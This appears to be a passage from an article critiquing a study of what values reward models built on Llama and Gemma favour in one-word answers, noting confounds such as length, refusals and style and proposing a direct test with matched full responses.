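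The study doesn't show that length and refusals are unimportant in ordinary comparisons. Two reward models trained on the same pairs can still learn different length preferences, which one-word answers can't reveal. The study also includes no choice between answering and refusing, so it provides no evidence about values concerning refusal. On full responses, differences between base models could also come from writing style, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour or penalise text according to how closely it resembles a particular language model's style.

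Christian and colleagues also did not compare the scores with preference labels. Whether a model scores "freedom" above "love" as a one-word answer might have little effect on which of two 300-word replies it scores higher. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers, but those were at most nine tokens, still much shorter than a normal chatbot response. All the prompts were questions about the best or worst thing, so there was no neutral set on which the difference should have disappeared.

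A direct test would use pairs of full responses to the same request for advice, matched on length and style. One response in each pair would emphasise independence and the other relationships. People would label the pairs, and reward models built on Llama and Gemma would score them. If the Llama models agreed more often with people who preferred independence, and the Gemma models with people who preferred relationships, the difference in agreement would be hard to attribute to length or refusals.
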